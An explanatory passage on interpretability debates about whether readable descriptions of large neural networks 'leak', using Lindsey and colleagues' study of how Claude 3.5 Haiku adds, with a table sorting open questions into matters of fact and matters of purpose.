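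Some participants in online AI safety debates give a more fundamental reason to doubt that large networks can be understood. They argue that any description of a large network above the level of directions and simple functions of them leaks, meaning that it leaves out something that affects the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For example, describing the exclusive-or network's hidden neurons as mismatch detectors leaks, because the output also depends on how the software treats zero. The low-level parts may not help much either, because combining them into an account of the whole network is very hard.

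Critics reply that we have good high-level descriptions of people, animals, companies and markets that often predict their behaviour. Defenders of the argument answer that these descriptions leak too, because they don't predict all behaviour accurately. By that standard, the lower level also leaks, since describing a network by its directions usually leaves out rounding errors. A critic can also accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for better predictions about situations nobody has seen before, especially dangerous ones.

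Every readable description of a large language model probably leaks. The evidence includes the size of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs and the fact that nearly every prompt they studied involved several mechanisms working in parallel. This matters less than it first appears to, because a description that leaks can still make good predictions. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds must leak, since it leaves out the error terms and most of the graph, yet it predicted that replacing one feature would change the model's output from 1995 to 1998. It is more useful to ask whether a description's leaks are rare and whether we can tell when to expect them.

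### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Some of these disputes concern how networks work, and experiments could settle them. Others concern what people want from an explanation.

| Question | Mainly about | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do concepts lie along straight directions? | Facts | Steering along the proposed direction and checking for garbled outputs |
| Does the original take the steps traced in its replacement? | Facts | Changing the original's activations and comparing the effects |
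| Can a readable description predict behaviour in new situations? | Facts | Making predictions before running the model |
| How much error is acceptable? | Purpose | Saying what the explanation is for |
| Must a person be able to follow the explanation? | Purpose | Deciding who or what will use it |
| Does safety require complete understanding? | Both | Measuring how often partial methods miss known problems, and deciding how many misses are tolerable |

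The dispute about leaks mixes the two kinds of question, because the two sides disagree partly about what makes a description good and not only about what networks contain. One side wants a description that predicts everything the network does, while the other will accept mistakes about ordinary behaviour if the description warns of dangerous behaviour. An experiment could measure how well a description meets either goal, but it couldn't settle which goal researchers should choose.

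The addition example raises the same problem. Suppose two people accept everything Lindsey and colleagues found about 36 + 59. One wants to know whether to trust the model's explanations of its own arithmetic, and she has learned enough to be suspicious. The other has to guarantee that the model will add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 correctly. He still needs to know what the error terms and attention patterns do, or he could test all 10,000 pairs.
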